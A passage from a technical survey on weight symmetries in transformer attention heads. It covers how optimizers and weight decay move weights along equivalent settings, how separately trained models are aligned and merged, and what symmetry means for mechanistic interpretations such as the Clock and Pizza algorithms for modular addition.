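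Ordinary gradient descent updates the weights directly, so its stability depends on the uncorrected curvature. Near a minimum, it is stable only if the step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. This limit is 0.45 at (2.056, 0.486) and 1 at (1, 1). Uncorrected sharpness therefore determines at which of the equivalent weights training can settle, even though it is a poor guide to what a network computes.

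### Finite steps and noisy gradients

For the one-number pair, we can calculate exactly how a gradient step of size η changes the imbalance:

new h = h (1 − η²r²), where r = qk − 1.

Unless the step is very large, each one reduces the imbalance a little. From q = 2 and k = 0.1, training ends at the following points:

| Step size | Final q | Final k | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.056 | 0.486 | 4.46 |
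| 0.1 | 2.047 | 0.489 | 4.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.573 | 0.636 | 2.88 |

With η = 0.1, h falls by only 1%. With η = 0.5, the endpoint of gradient flow would be unstable because its curvature exceeds 2/0.5 = 4. The product overshoots 1 several times, and these large errors reduce h from 3.99 to 2.07.

Neural networks often train at the edge of stability, where the largest curvature stays near 2/η and the weights oscillate. Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis study this regime with a differential equation for the averaged path. In the one-number model, oscillation along a single direction always pulls h towards zero. The pull ends when the oscillation does, so some imbalance usually remains. Any stable endpoint has

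|h| ≤ 2√(1/η² − 1),

which is 3.46 for η = 0.5. For matrices, they show that oscillation along one direction can change only one combination of the entries of D at any given moment.

Kunin and colleagues studied the effect in VGG-16, an image network without attention. They derived equations for the formerly conserved quantities that account for step size, momentum, weight decay and random batches, and the equations matched the measurements. According to Zhao and colleagues, Kunin's group also found that the imbalance decreases exponentially with large learning rates.

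Noise from random batches has a similar effect. The gradients from a single batch also have the form KG and QGᵀ, so noise does not change D to first order. But it keeps r from settling at zero, so h continues to shrink after the average loss has stopped falling. If r fluctuates around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 and η is 0.1, h shrinks by about 0.25% per step and halves in about 280 steps.

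For matrices, a step changes D by

η² (∇_Q ∇_Qᵀ − ∇_K ∇_Kᵀ).

The drift stops when the two gradient terms are equal on average. This need not happen at D = 0, so noise that balances the gradients may leave the weights unbalanced.

### What Adam does differently

Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. In an idealized version, every weight moves at the same speed, and the sign of its gradient determines only the direction. From q = 2 and k = 0.1, both weights increase equally, so training conserves q − k instead of q² − k². It ends at q ≈ 2.33 and k ≈ 0.43 with a curvature of 5.61, which is even higher than with gradient flow.

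For matrices, this idealized Adam does not generally conserve D. Rotating the queries and keys together mixes their entries. Because Adam divides each entry's gradient by its own size, its step after the rotation is generally not the rotated version of its original step. Two initializations that differ only by a rotation can therefore lead to different functions. Under gradient descent they lead to the same function, although initializations that differ by a stretch may not.

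### Weight decay and low rank

The penalty on squared weights, known as weight decay, varies along the fiber, so it gives training a reason to move along the valley. For the one-number pair, the loss becomes

½(qk − 1)² + (λ/2)(q² + k²).

Under gradient flow, h now decays like e^(−2λt). If λ is below 1, the minima are q = k = ±√(1 − λ). If λ is 1 or more, the only minimum is q = k = 0.

With λ = 0.01 and a starting point of (2, 0.1), training first reaches the valley near (2.06, 0.49) within a few units of time. It then moves along the valley towards q = k ≈ 0.995, and h takes about 230 units to fall to 1% of its initial value. During this second stage, the weights change considerably with little effect on the function.

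For matrices, D decays at the same rate, so KKᵀ and QQᵀ become equal. If A has rank a, equivalent weights with the same penalty then differ only by rotations and reflections of the queries and keys. In a head of size 64, this leaves 2,016 of the 4,096 flat directions. For the one-number pair, the only remaining freedom is to flip the signs of q and k together.

The smallest penalty for any K and Q with product A is λ times the sum of A's singular values, the factors by which A stretches space along its main directions. This is because the sum of the singular values of KᵀQ is at most the product of the overall sizes of K and Q, which is at most half the sum of the squares of those sizes. A balanced pair reaches this minimum. In the two-token example from the first section, the smallest possible sum of squares is 2√13, or about 7.2, compared with 9 for the original K and Q.

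Minimizing the penalized loss is therefore the same as minimizing the original loss plus λ times the sum of the singular values of A, over matrices of rank at most a. The penalty favors low rank because it reduces every singular value by a fixed amount instead of a fixed proportion. Suppose the loss is half the squared distance between A and a target matrix with singular values 2, 0.5 and 0.05, and λ is 0.1.

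| Penalty | Singular values of the best A | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| On the squared entries of K and Q | 1.9, 0.4, 0 | 2 |
| On the squared entries of A itself | 1.82, 0.45, 0.045 | 3 |

Weight decay can also turn the low-rank saddles of a head into minima. Moving the shared zero rows of K and Q to kᵢ and qᵢ now changes the loss by about

kᵢᵀG qᵢ + (λ/2)(|kᵢ|² + |qᵢ|²).

With the penalty, an additional direction in A grows only if it lowers the loss at a rate of more than λ, which requires the largest singular value of G to exceed λ. This bias towards low rank has been proved, unlike the one that singular points have been proposed to cause. The same argument applies to the product of a head's output and value matrices.

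How far the argument applies to a trained transformer depends on the optimizer. AdamW, a common variant of Adam, shrinks every weight by a fixed fraction at each step instead of adding the penalty to the gradient. In the idealized one-number example, this still balances q and k, because their difference decays like e^(−λt). But AdamW does not minimize the penalized loss, so the exact result about singular values does not apply. Training may also end before the weights are balanced.

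### Moving along the fiber on purpose

Teleportation moves the weights to a different point of their fiber during training, and ordinary gradient steps then continue from there. Zhao and colleagues describe several ways to choose the new point. One picks it at random, which increases the expected size of the gradient, and training converged faster in experiments. Another searches for the point with the largest gradient.

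The second method is related to Newton's method, which corrects the gradient for curvature by multiplying it by the inverse of the Hessian. At a point where the gradient is largest among all points with the same loss, the gradient is an eigenvector of the Hessian, so an ordinary gradient step points in the same direction as a Newton step.

For the one-number pair, moving from (0.447, 0.447) to (2, 0.1) leaves the function unchanged but makes gradient flow about three times as fast. Gradient descent speeds up less, because the higher curvature requires a smaller step. If we set the step size to one over the final curvature in each case, p exceeds 0.99 after four steps from the first point and after two from the second. The gradient grows without bound as q increases and k decreases, so there is no best point to move to, and a practical method has to limit how far it moves.

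Other methods minimize the size of the weights, which balances incoming and outgoing weights in networks with ReLU activations. Zhao and colleagues report that alternating such moves with gradient steps improved training speed and test accuracy. In *Improving Convergence and Generalization Using Parameter Symmetries* (2023), Zhao and colleagues also use teleportation to change the curvature, and report that this improved generalization. A move within a fiber doesn't change the function, so any improvement in test error has to come from the gradient steps that follow.

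One can also design an optimizer for which the position in the fiber does not matter. Natural gradient descent, for example, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the network's predictions. Equivalent weights stay equivalent throughout training if the steps are infinitely small, but only approximately so if the steps are finite.

### Do the conserved quantities matter?

The final function of the one-number pair is the same for every value of h. For that function, D is only a coordinate for the flat directions, because moving along a fiber changes D but not the network's behavior. Energy in physics is different, since a gas with high energy behaves very differently from one with low energy. This difference is a reason to doubt that conserved quantities reveal much about learning.

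But D also determines how fast the weights learn and the curvature where training ends, and that curvature determines which step sizes are stable. Zhao and colleagues report that conserved quantities correlate strongly with both convergence speed and sharpness in small two-layer networks. Some proven bounds on convergence speed also include the imbalance explicitly.

When the data do not determine a single function, D can even affect which function the network learns. Suppose K and Q are 2 × 2 matrices and the training loss depends only on the sum of the two diagonal entries of A:

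½(A₁₁ + A₂₂ − 1)².

We start gradient flow with K = 0 and two different choices of Q:

| Initial Q | Conserved D | Final A |
|---|---|---|
| [1 0; 0 1] | [1 0; 0 1] | [0.5 0; 0 0.5] |
| [2 0; 0 1] | [4 0; 0 1] | [0.8 0; 0 0.2] |

At the start, A is zero in both cases, so both heads compute the same function. Both runs reach zero loss, but the learned functions differ. The score of the token (1, 0) with itself is 0.5 after the first run and 0.8 after the second. In this example, the two diagonal entries of A grow in proportion to those of D.

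## Aligning two separately trained transformers

Two training runs of the same transformer from different random starts usually end at weights that look unrelated. The heads are in a different order, corresponding heads use different bases for queries and keys, and the runs may have learned different functions. To find out how much of the difference comes from symmetry, researchers apply symmetries to one model to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. Then they average the two sets of weights and test how well the averaged model performs.

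### The barrier between two models

Let θ and θ′ be the weights of the two models and L the loss. The points on the straight line between them are λθ + (1 − λ)θ′, with λ between 0 and 1. The loss barrier is the largest value along this line of

L(λθ + (1 − λ)θ′) − [λL(θ) + (1 − λ)L(θ′)].

If the barrier is close to zero, the models are linearly mode connected. Mode connectivity in general also allows curved paths of low loss. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) traces these to work by two groups in the late 2010s.

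Without alignment, even equivalent models can have a high loss barrier between them. For example, the head from the first section has K = [1 0; 1 1] and Q = [2 1; 0 1]. Rotating all its queries and keys by 90 degrees gives K′ = [−1 −1; 1 0] and Q′ = [0 −1; 2 1], and the attention matrix is still [2 2; 0 1]. But averaging K with K′ and Q with Q′ gives the attention matrix [1 1; 0 0.5], which halves every score. After a rotation by 180 degrees, both averages would be zero, and with softmax the averaged head would attend equally to all tokens.

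Permuting neurons had already removed such barriers between some ordinary networks. *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) recounts that a method called Git Re-Basin linearly connected two separately trained ResNets, a type of image network.

### Matching the heads

Tran and colleagues align attention layers in two stages. They first decide which head of one model corresponds to which head of the other. Comparing the matrices K, Q, V and O directly would be misleading, because equivalent heads can have very different ones. The products A = KᵀQ and B = OV don't depend on the basis inside the head, so the cost of pairing head i of the first model with head j of the second is

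‖Aᵢ − A′ⱼ‖² + ‖Bᵢ − B′ⱼ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries.

The best pairing has the lowest total mismatch between heads, and pairing the most similar heads first does not always find it. If one model has heads A1 and A2 and the other has B1 and B2, the mismatch might be 1 for A1 and B1, 9 for A2 and B2, and 2 for each of the other two combinations. Pairing A1 with B1 first leaves A2 with B2, for a total of 10, while the other pairing totals 4. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the best pairing without trying them all, in a number of steps proportional to the cube of the number of heads.

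The second stage looks for an invertible matrix C that brings the queries and keys of each pair of heads together by minimizing

‖K − CK′‖² + ‖Q − C⁻ᵀQ′‖².

No simple formula gives the best C in general, but there is one if C must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation or reflection. In that case C⁻ᵀ = C, and expanding the squares leaves a constant minus twice the trace of CᵀM, with

M = KK′ᵀ + QQ′ᵀ.

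The singular value decomposition writes M as UΣWᵀ, where U and W are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with the singular values as its entries. The trace of CᵀM equals the trace of (WᵀCᵀU)Σ. The matrix in brackets is orthogonal, so none of its entries exceeds 1, and the trace is at most the sum of the singular values. It reaches this maximum when

C = UWᵀ.

This solves the orthogonal Procrustes problem. For the rotated head above, M = [−2 6; −3 2] and C = [0 1; −1 0], which rotates the queries and keys back exactly. The same calculation with V and O aligns the values and outputs.

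Tran and colleagues start from this solution and use gradient descent to search over all invertible matrices. With rotary position encoding, C can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates, so the problem splits into one small search per pair.

They tested the stages on six-layer vision transformers (ViTs) and BERT models that differed only in their first attention layer. Matching the order of the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier. The orthogonal matrices reduced it to between 10% and 16%, and gradient descent to between 7% and 11%. Weight decay may help explain why orthogonal matrices work so well, since it tends to leave equivalent heads differing only by rotations and reflections.

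### Closer weights are not enough

*Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) applies the same orthogonal solution to model fusion, which merges several trained models into one. The method brought two ViTs closer together in weight space than permutation-based methods did. But when the weights were averaged, accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, rose only from 7.6% to 10.2%, about the level of random guessing. With a more elaborate merging method, accuracy rose from 32.1% to 32.5%.

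In Zhang and colleagues' language experiments, matching raised the averaged model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 27.5 to 31.3 for DeBERTa models trained to find names in text. For RoBERTa models, the score stayed at 60.9. They made these models by fine-tuning a shared pretrained model on different datasets, so the results are weak evidence about models trained from different random starts.

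### Learning the alignment

Aligning a complete transformer also means aligning its feed-forward neurons and residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* rotates the whole residual stream with a single orthogonal matrix, found by solving a Procrustes problem for all the matrices that read from the stream or write to it. The method then matches heads by their products and neurons by their incoming and outgoing weights. Because these choices depend on one another, the method repeats them. On ViTs, the barrier stopped falling after five rounds.

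This procedure, called weight matching, needs no data, but it minimizes the distance between weights rather than the loss. Learned matching starts from the transformations found by weight matching and adjusts them by gradient descent on the loss of averaged models. Each endpoint model still computes its original function because all the transformations are symmetries.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) extends the method by transforming both models and also learning the matrices inside each head. The first three rows of the table come from *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, and the others come from Li and Shen. Pythia is a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI.

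| Models | Test data | Barrier without alignment | After weight matching | After learned matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-layer ViT | CIFAR-10 | 1.69 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer ViT | CIFAR-100 | 2.46 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Six-layer GPT-2 | BookCorpus | 4.35 | 1.57 | 0.41 |
| ViT-Large | ImageNet | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 160 million parameters | WikiText | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | WikiText | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

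The barrier fell from 3.74 to 0.18 for the largest Pythia pair that Li and Shen tested, two models with 6.9 billion parameters. It fell from 8.10 to 1.53 for two versions of OLMo-7B, another language model.

Weight matching removed most of the barrier in the small models but hardly any in the larger ones. In the small models, learned matching left the pairing of heads and neurons essentially unchanged and mainly made small corrections to the rotation of the residual stream. Restricting this rotation to a permutation of coordinates raised the barrier for GPT-2 after learned matching from 0.41 to 1.58.

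### How much of the drop is symmetry?

The low barriers for the larger models partly reflect training on the test domain. The two Pythia models with 6.9 billion parameters have perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0 on WikiText, where perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token and lower is better. After learned matching, an equal mix has a perplexity of 15.7, but mixes of 90% of one model and 10% of the other have 9.7 or 9.8, lower than either model alone.

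Before alignment, the same uneven mixes were worse than the original models. Li and Shen trained the transformations on WikiText's training text for 20,000 steps, and the shared rotation alone has about 8.4 million free parameters in models of this size. A symmetry cannot improve the two original models, but it changes every mix between them, so training probably adapted the mixes to this kind of text. The loss in the middle rises by about 0.48, not 0.18, when measured from the lowest points on the path.

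The mix loses more ability on other tests. On the science questions in SciQ, the original Pythia model with 1 billion parameters answers 83.9% correctly. The mix answers 35.5% correctly without alignment and 64.4% after learned matching. On PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, accuracy falls from 71.0% to 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Li and Shen acknowledge this gap and suggest that training the transformations on more data might narrow it.

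### What a low barrier shows

A low barrier after alignment shows that the two aligned models lie in one connected region of low loss. If the alignment uses only rotations, the original weights are connected too, because one can rotate a model gradually without changing its loss and then follow the straight line to the other model. One cannot swap heads or neurons gradually in this way, so after a permutation the straight line connects one model to a relabelled copy of the other.

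Aligning pairs of networks also doesn't establish that all runs share one region. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes several versions of the claim and argues that earlier experiments support only a weak one. A stronger version would require alignments that connect many networks to one another at once. The paper gives first evidence for this by showing that aligning two networks with a third, unrelated one lowers the barrier between the first two. The effect grows with network width.

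Two models can have a low barrier between them and still compute different functions. In the last example of the previous section, two runs reached zero loss with different heads, one with diagonal entries 0.5 and 0.5 in A and the other with 0.8 and 0.2. Averaging their queries and keys gives entries of about 0.66 and 0.34. The training loss depends only on the sum of the entries, which is now 1.01 instead of 1, so the barrier is only about 0.00005.

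The average of two networks can even preserve the computations of both. In *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025) averaged separately trained image classifiers without aligning them. When the networks were 16 to 32 times their usual width and the averaged network's outputs were rescaled by a single factor, the barriers were below 0.1. Even randomly permuting the neurons did little harm.

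The explanation is that each network's activations lie almost entirely in directions that the other network's next layer ignores. Let W and W′ be the two networks' weight matrices in some layer, and z and z′ the activations that enter it. If Wz′ and W′z are both zero, then

(W + W′)(z + z′) = Wz + W′z′.

The merged layer therefore performs both computations without mixing them, and the final output is a weighted sum of the two networks' outputs. This also requires the activation function to treat the two parts separately, which Ito and colleagues found to be approximately true.

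Merging can succeed even when the two networks do different jobs. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai (2026), in *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality*, look for permutations that minimize interference between the networks instead of making their weights similar. They then add the weights instead of averaging them, so that the signal does not shrink from layer to layer. They merged a network trained on handwritten digits with one trained on pictures of clothing, which weight matching struggled to do.

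These networks were not transformers, and it is unclear how much the same effect contributes to the low barriers in the table. But they show that merging can succeed even when the parts of two models do not correspond. Low barriers are therefore weak evidence that two runs use the same mechanism, especially since one task can have several solutions.

### Why some barriers remain

Tran and colleagues found barriers that their alignment could not remove. They gave parts of a trained model new random weights and retrained only those parts, with different random seeds. The aligned models were reliably connected when they retrained only attention layers, but when they retrained all attention and feed-forward blocks, the models were connected only on small datasets. On ImageNet, WikiText-103 and two other large text datasets, barriers remained even though Tran and colleagues tried many orders of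 the heads. They suggest that larger datasets and models make the landscape too complex for straight low-loss paths.

Li and Shen found much lower barriers in larger models, which counts against this explanation. The difference probably comes from the method. Tran and colleagues align weights without using the loss, and the matching they describe covers heads and feed-forward neurons but not the rotation of the residual stream. In Li and Shen's experiments, weight matching also failed on large models, even when it included that rotation.

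A remaining barrier can also mean that the search missed a better alignment. Li and Shen prove that transforming both models can achieve nothing more than transforming one, because only the relative transformation affects the loss along the line. Yet for Pythia with 160 million parameters, transforming both lowered the barrier from 0.27 to 0.18 because it made the search easier. The starting point also matters. On CIFAR-10, learned matching eliminated the barrier within two passes through the data when it began with weight matching, but some barrier remained after 15 passes when it did not.

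The measured barrier is therefore only an upper limit on the barrier under the best alignment. Tran and colleagues point out that there is generally no way to certify that an alignment is the best one, which makes it hard to prove that two models are not connected.

Some barriers may reflect real differences between the models. In each of Li and Shen's Pythia pairs, one model was trained on a large text collection called the Pile and the other on the same collection without duplicates. For the pair with 1.4 billion parameters, the barrier after learned matching was 0.19. The barrier was 0.55 for another pair, with 1.8 billion parameters, whose training data differed more because one model was trained on the Pile and the other on educational web pages. This fits the idea that different data lead to functions that no symmetry can align, but the two pairs also differ in architecture. Li and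 Shen suggest that training data, initialization and optimization are possible causes of the much higher barrier between the OLMo models, but they did not test these separately.

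## Reading a mechanism from trained weights: the case of modular addition

A low barrier between two networks does not show that they work in the same way. Researchers usually learn how a network works by examining its parts. Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe trained weights as an algorithm that people can follow, but equivalent weights limit what such a description can show. One test is Konda's condition for inferring a property from a function, which requires the property to be the same for every equivalent weight setting. A claim that fails this test may correctly describe one set of matrices, but it doesn't describe what the model learned to compute.

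### Which claims pass the test

Claims about single coordinates of queries or keys can be true for one set of weights and false for an equivalent set. In the two-token example from the first section, the second query coordinate was 0 for the token (1, 0) and 1 for the token (0, 1), so it looked like a detector for the second token. The transformation with C left the scores and outputs unchanged, but the same coordinate became −2 for the first token and 0 for the second, so it looked like a detector for the first.

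*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each attention head by two matrix products that do not depend on the basis inside the head. The query-key product, A = KᵀQ, determines which tokens the head attends to. The output-value product, B = OV, determines how information from those tokens affects the head's output.

Both products still change under the shared rotation R of the residual stream, which turns A into RARᵀ. For one-layer models, Elhage and colleagues also include the embedding matrix E and the final output matrix U, which gives EᵀAE and UBE. The rotation cancels in these longer products, and their rows and columns correspond to words and word pieces rather than arbitrary coordinates. However, with a vocabulary of 50,000, each product has 2.5 billion entries.

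The tables can also be used to predict behavior. One table determines where a head attends and the other determines which next tokens it promotes, so the two can't be coordinated. If a head makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models.

Even the products can fail the test for exceptional weights. The key-value swap gives some lightning heads two different attention matrices for the same function, and in some layers the scores do not affect the function at all. A head's index also has no meaning, since heads can be reordered without changing the function.

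Individual neurons in a feed-forward layer with ReLU are more meaningful than query coordinates. The layer's known symmetries can reorder neurons and rescale them by positive factors but cannot mix them, so a claim that some neuron responds to a certain pattern remains true under these symmetries. This matters for modular addition, where much of the evidence concerns neurons.

### Two ways to add on a clock

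Modular addition means adding two numbers, a and b, and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers on this task with p = 59. Each network receives a and b as tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for each possible answer c. One network used ordinary attention, while another had every attention weight fixed at one.

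Both networks learned to place the numbers on circles. In suitable coordinates, the embedding of a is

E(a) = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πk/p,

where k is a whole number that can differ from circle to circle. An ordinary clock face has p = 12 and k = 1.

The Clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds the angles. It uses identities such as

cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb.

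This requires multiplying coordinates of one number by coordinates of the other. Attention can do that because it multiplies values by attention weights, and both depend on the input.

The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two embeddings, which lies inside the circle:

½(E(a) + E(b)) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the center, so the line determines the answer. To compute the answer, the network has to double the midpoint's angle. It can do this approximately with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value.

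Three sums that equal 1 on a 12-hour clock show the difference:

| Sum | Angles of the two numbers | Clock: sum of the angles | Pizza: angle of the midpoint | Midpoint's distance from the center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | 0° and 30° | 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 8 + 5 | 240° and 150° | 390°, or 30° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° and 90° | 390°, or 30° | 15° | 0.26 |

Doubling the midpoint's angle gives 30° in every row, but the signal is weaker the closer the midpoint is to the center. For opposite numbers it vanishes. The midpoints for 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 are both at the center, although the answers are 8 and 10. The two algorithms therefore produce different logits:

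- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different k, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, it answered 32.8% of the sums correctly, compared with 91.4% when they kept three. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles for full accuracy.

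### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues used three tests. The first compares the gradients of the logits with respect to E(a) and E(b). Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so its two gradients are equal, while Clock's generally differ. The average cosine similarity between the gradients was 0.99 with constant attention and 0.33 with ordinary attention.

The second test measures how strongly the correct answer's logit depends on the difference a − b. It divides the logit's typical spread among pairs with the same difference by its spread among all pairs, so a value near zero means that the difference almost determines the logit. The ratio was 0.17 with constant attention, as expected for the Pizza algorithm, and 0.85 with ordinary attention.

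For the third test, they isolated single circles in the network with constant attention and compared the resulting logits with the two formulas. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation and the Clock formula about 75%.

Clock and Pizza networks give the same answers but different logits, so they are different functions and their weights are not equivalent. Symmetry therefore doesn't prevent anyone from telling them apart, but it does affect two of the tests. In a network without normalization, changing the coordinates of the embeddings can alter the cosine similarity between two gradients unless they are parallel. Adding the same vector to every row of the output matrix shifts all the logits for an input equally. This doesn't change the predicted probabilities, but it can change the result of the second test. Weight decay shrinks this shared vector, so the comparison is probably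 fair for networks trained with weight decay.

To see what determines the outcome, Zhong and colleagues mixed the two kinds of attention, using

α · (learned attention weight) + (1 − α) · 1.

Low values of α led to Pizza and high values to Clock, with a fairly sharp transition between them. The transition moved to higher α in wider networks. The proposed explanation is that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention. Here a detail of the architecture shifts the outcome, whereas in the earlier example of positional and semantic solutions, the amount of data decided which solution was best.

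These results cover only networks whose embeddings form circles. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained met their criterion for circular structure, and at most 12% of those with two to four layers did, although *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls such structure a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. In some of the other networks, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

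### One algorithm after all?

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers argue that the contrast between Clock and Pizza is misleading. The first, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), treats the two as implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm modeled on the Chinese remainder theorem.

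That theorem splits a calculation into smaller ones. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 leaves remainder 1 after division by 3 and remainder 1 after division by 4, and 1 is the only hour with both properties. A prime such as 59 cannot be split in this way, but a network can do something similar with waves. McCracken and colleagues find that the input to a first-layer neuron is usually close to

cos(2πf(a − s)/p) + cos(2πf(b − s′)/p),

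with a frequency f and shifts s and s′. Suppose f = 17, which is the k of one of the circles that Zhong and colleagues found. Because 17 × 7 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1, increasing a by 7 moves it only 1/59 of the way around this circle. The neuron therefore treats 0, 7, 14 and 21 as neighbors. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of such neighbors, and several frequencies together single out one number.

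According to a bound that McCracken and colleagues prove for an idealized network, only five random frequencies are enough for p = 59 to give the correct logit a lead of at least 10% of its own value, with 90% probability. Nine are enough for a modulus a hundred times as large. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. Replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved full accuracy across a wide range of training settings, although transformers needed more complicated waves after the first layer.

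This argument unifies the two algorithms by describing them less precisely. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a way of exploring a network that programmers can implement with different data structures. Two such implementations can still differ in ways that matter to someone debugging them.

The second paper makes a stronger claim. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with ordinary attention do not learn the Clock representation at all. If a first-layer neuron has the same phase φ for both inputs, then

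cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

All neurons of this frequency then depend on only two numbers, the coordinates of E(a) + E(b). This vector is twice the midpoint used in the Pizza algorithm, so the inputs fill a disc. With unrelated phases, the neurons would depend on four numbers, and the inputs would form a torus, the surface of a doughnut. In the Clock representation, pairs (a, b) with the same modular sum would coincide, and the inputs would form a circle.

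Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained hundreds of networks and recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. With both constant and ordinary attention, these peaks clustered where a = b, which indicates equal phases. The distance between the two distributions of peaks was about 0.02, compared with about 0.10 between the constant-attention networks and simple networks that add the embeddings directly. They also downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' Clock models and examined a group of its neurons. Two directions explained more than 99% of the variation within the group, and the inputs formed a disc.

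The shape of a representation is suitable evidence here because it passes the invariance test. An invertible change of coordinates can stretch a circle into an ellipse but can't turn it into a disc.

The disc weakens the claim that ordinary attention adds angles before the feed-forward layer. The measured differences in gradients and logits remain, so the networks with constant and ordinary attention still compute different functions. The safest reading is that they share their main representation but use it differently. It is unknown how far this extends beyond modular addition.

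### Many explanations for one set of weights

Even a single network may have more than one valid explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

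One can build XOR from simpler logic gates in several ways, such as:

- (x OR y) AND NOT (x AND y)
- (x AND NOT y) OR (y AND NOT x)

The researchers asked which of these ways the network uses and where, and they followed the two strategies that are common in the field.

The first strategy is to find a circuit, a part of the network that reproduces the behavior on its own, and then interpret its neurons. Méloux and colleagues ran each candidate circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 with perfect accuracy. They then looked for ways to assign each neuron a logic gate that matched its activations. Each circuit had 535.8 such interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

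The second strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that carry its intermediate results. Researchers test a match by replacing these neurons' activations with those from another input and checking whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

As the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five, the median number of explanations grew from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates.

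The same weights have several explanations because the criteria for a good explanation are too weak to narrow them to one. The weights stay fixed throughout, so equivalent weights are not why there are several, and a complete list of symmetries can't reduce the number.

Similarly, a language model can contain several different circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, studied how GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". After finding one circuit, they searched for another while penalizing reuse of the first one's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, and both had 100% accuracy. A third had just three connections, none of which was indispensable.

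The accuracy measure was lenient, however, requiring only that the model give the correct name a higher probability than the other name in the sentence. Three of about 32,500 connections can be enough to pass, which suggests that the test captures a small part of what GPT-2 does with such sentences.

### Better tests, simpler circuits or several answers

One response is to test whether circuits that look different also work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some circuits came from prompts with common tokens and others from prompts with rare ones. The two groups had different connections, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a shared core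 recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between the two kinds of prompt confirmed that the representations were interchangeable.

A negative result like this could mean the tests are too weak, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow two rules that demonstrably used different components. The same tests detected the difference. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) instead varied seven defensible choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. One therefore has to check in each case whether a structural difference matters.

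The result can depend on the choice of intervention. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. The neurons carried a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no sign that they held information about any particular city. The zeroing result alone could be mistaken for evidence that they store knowledge about capitals.

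In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the first step's question often changed the answer to that of the first step, for example from Scar to Simba. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change it alone.

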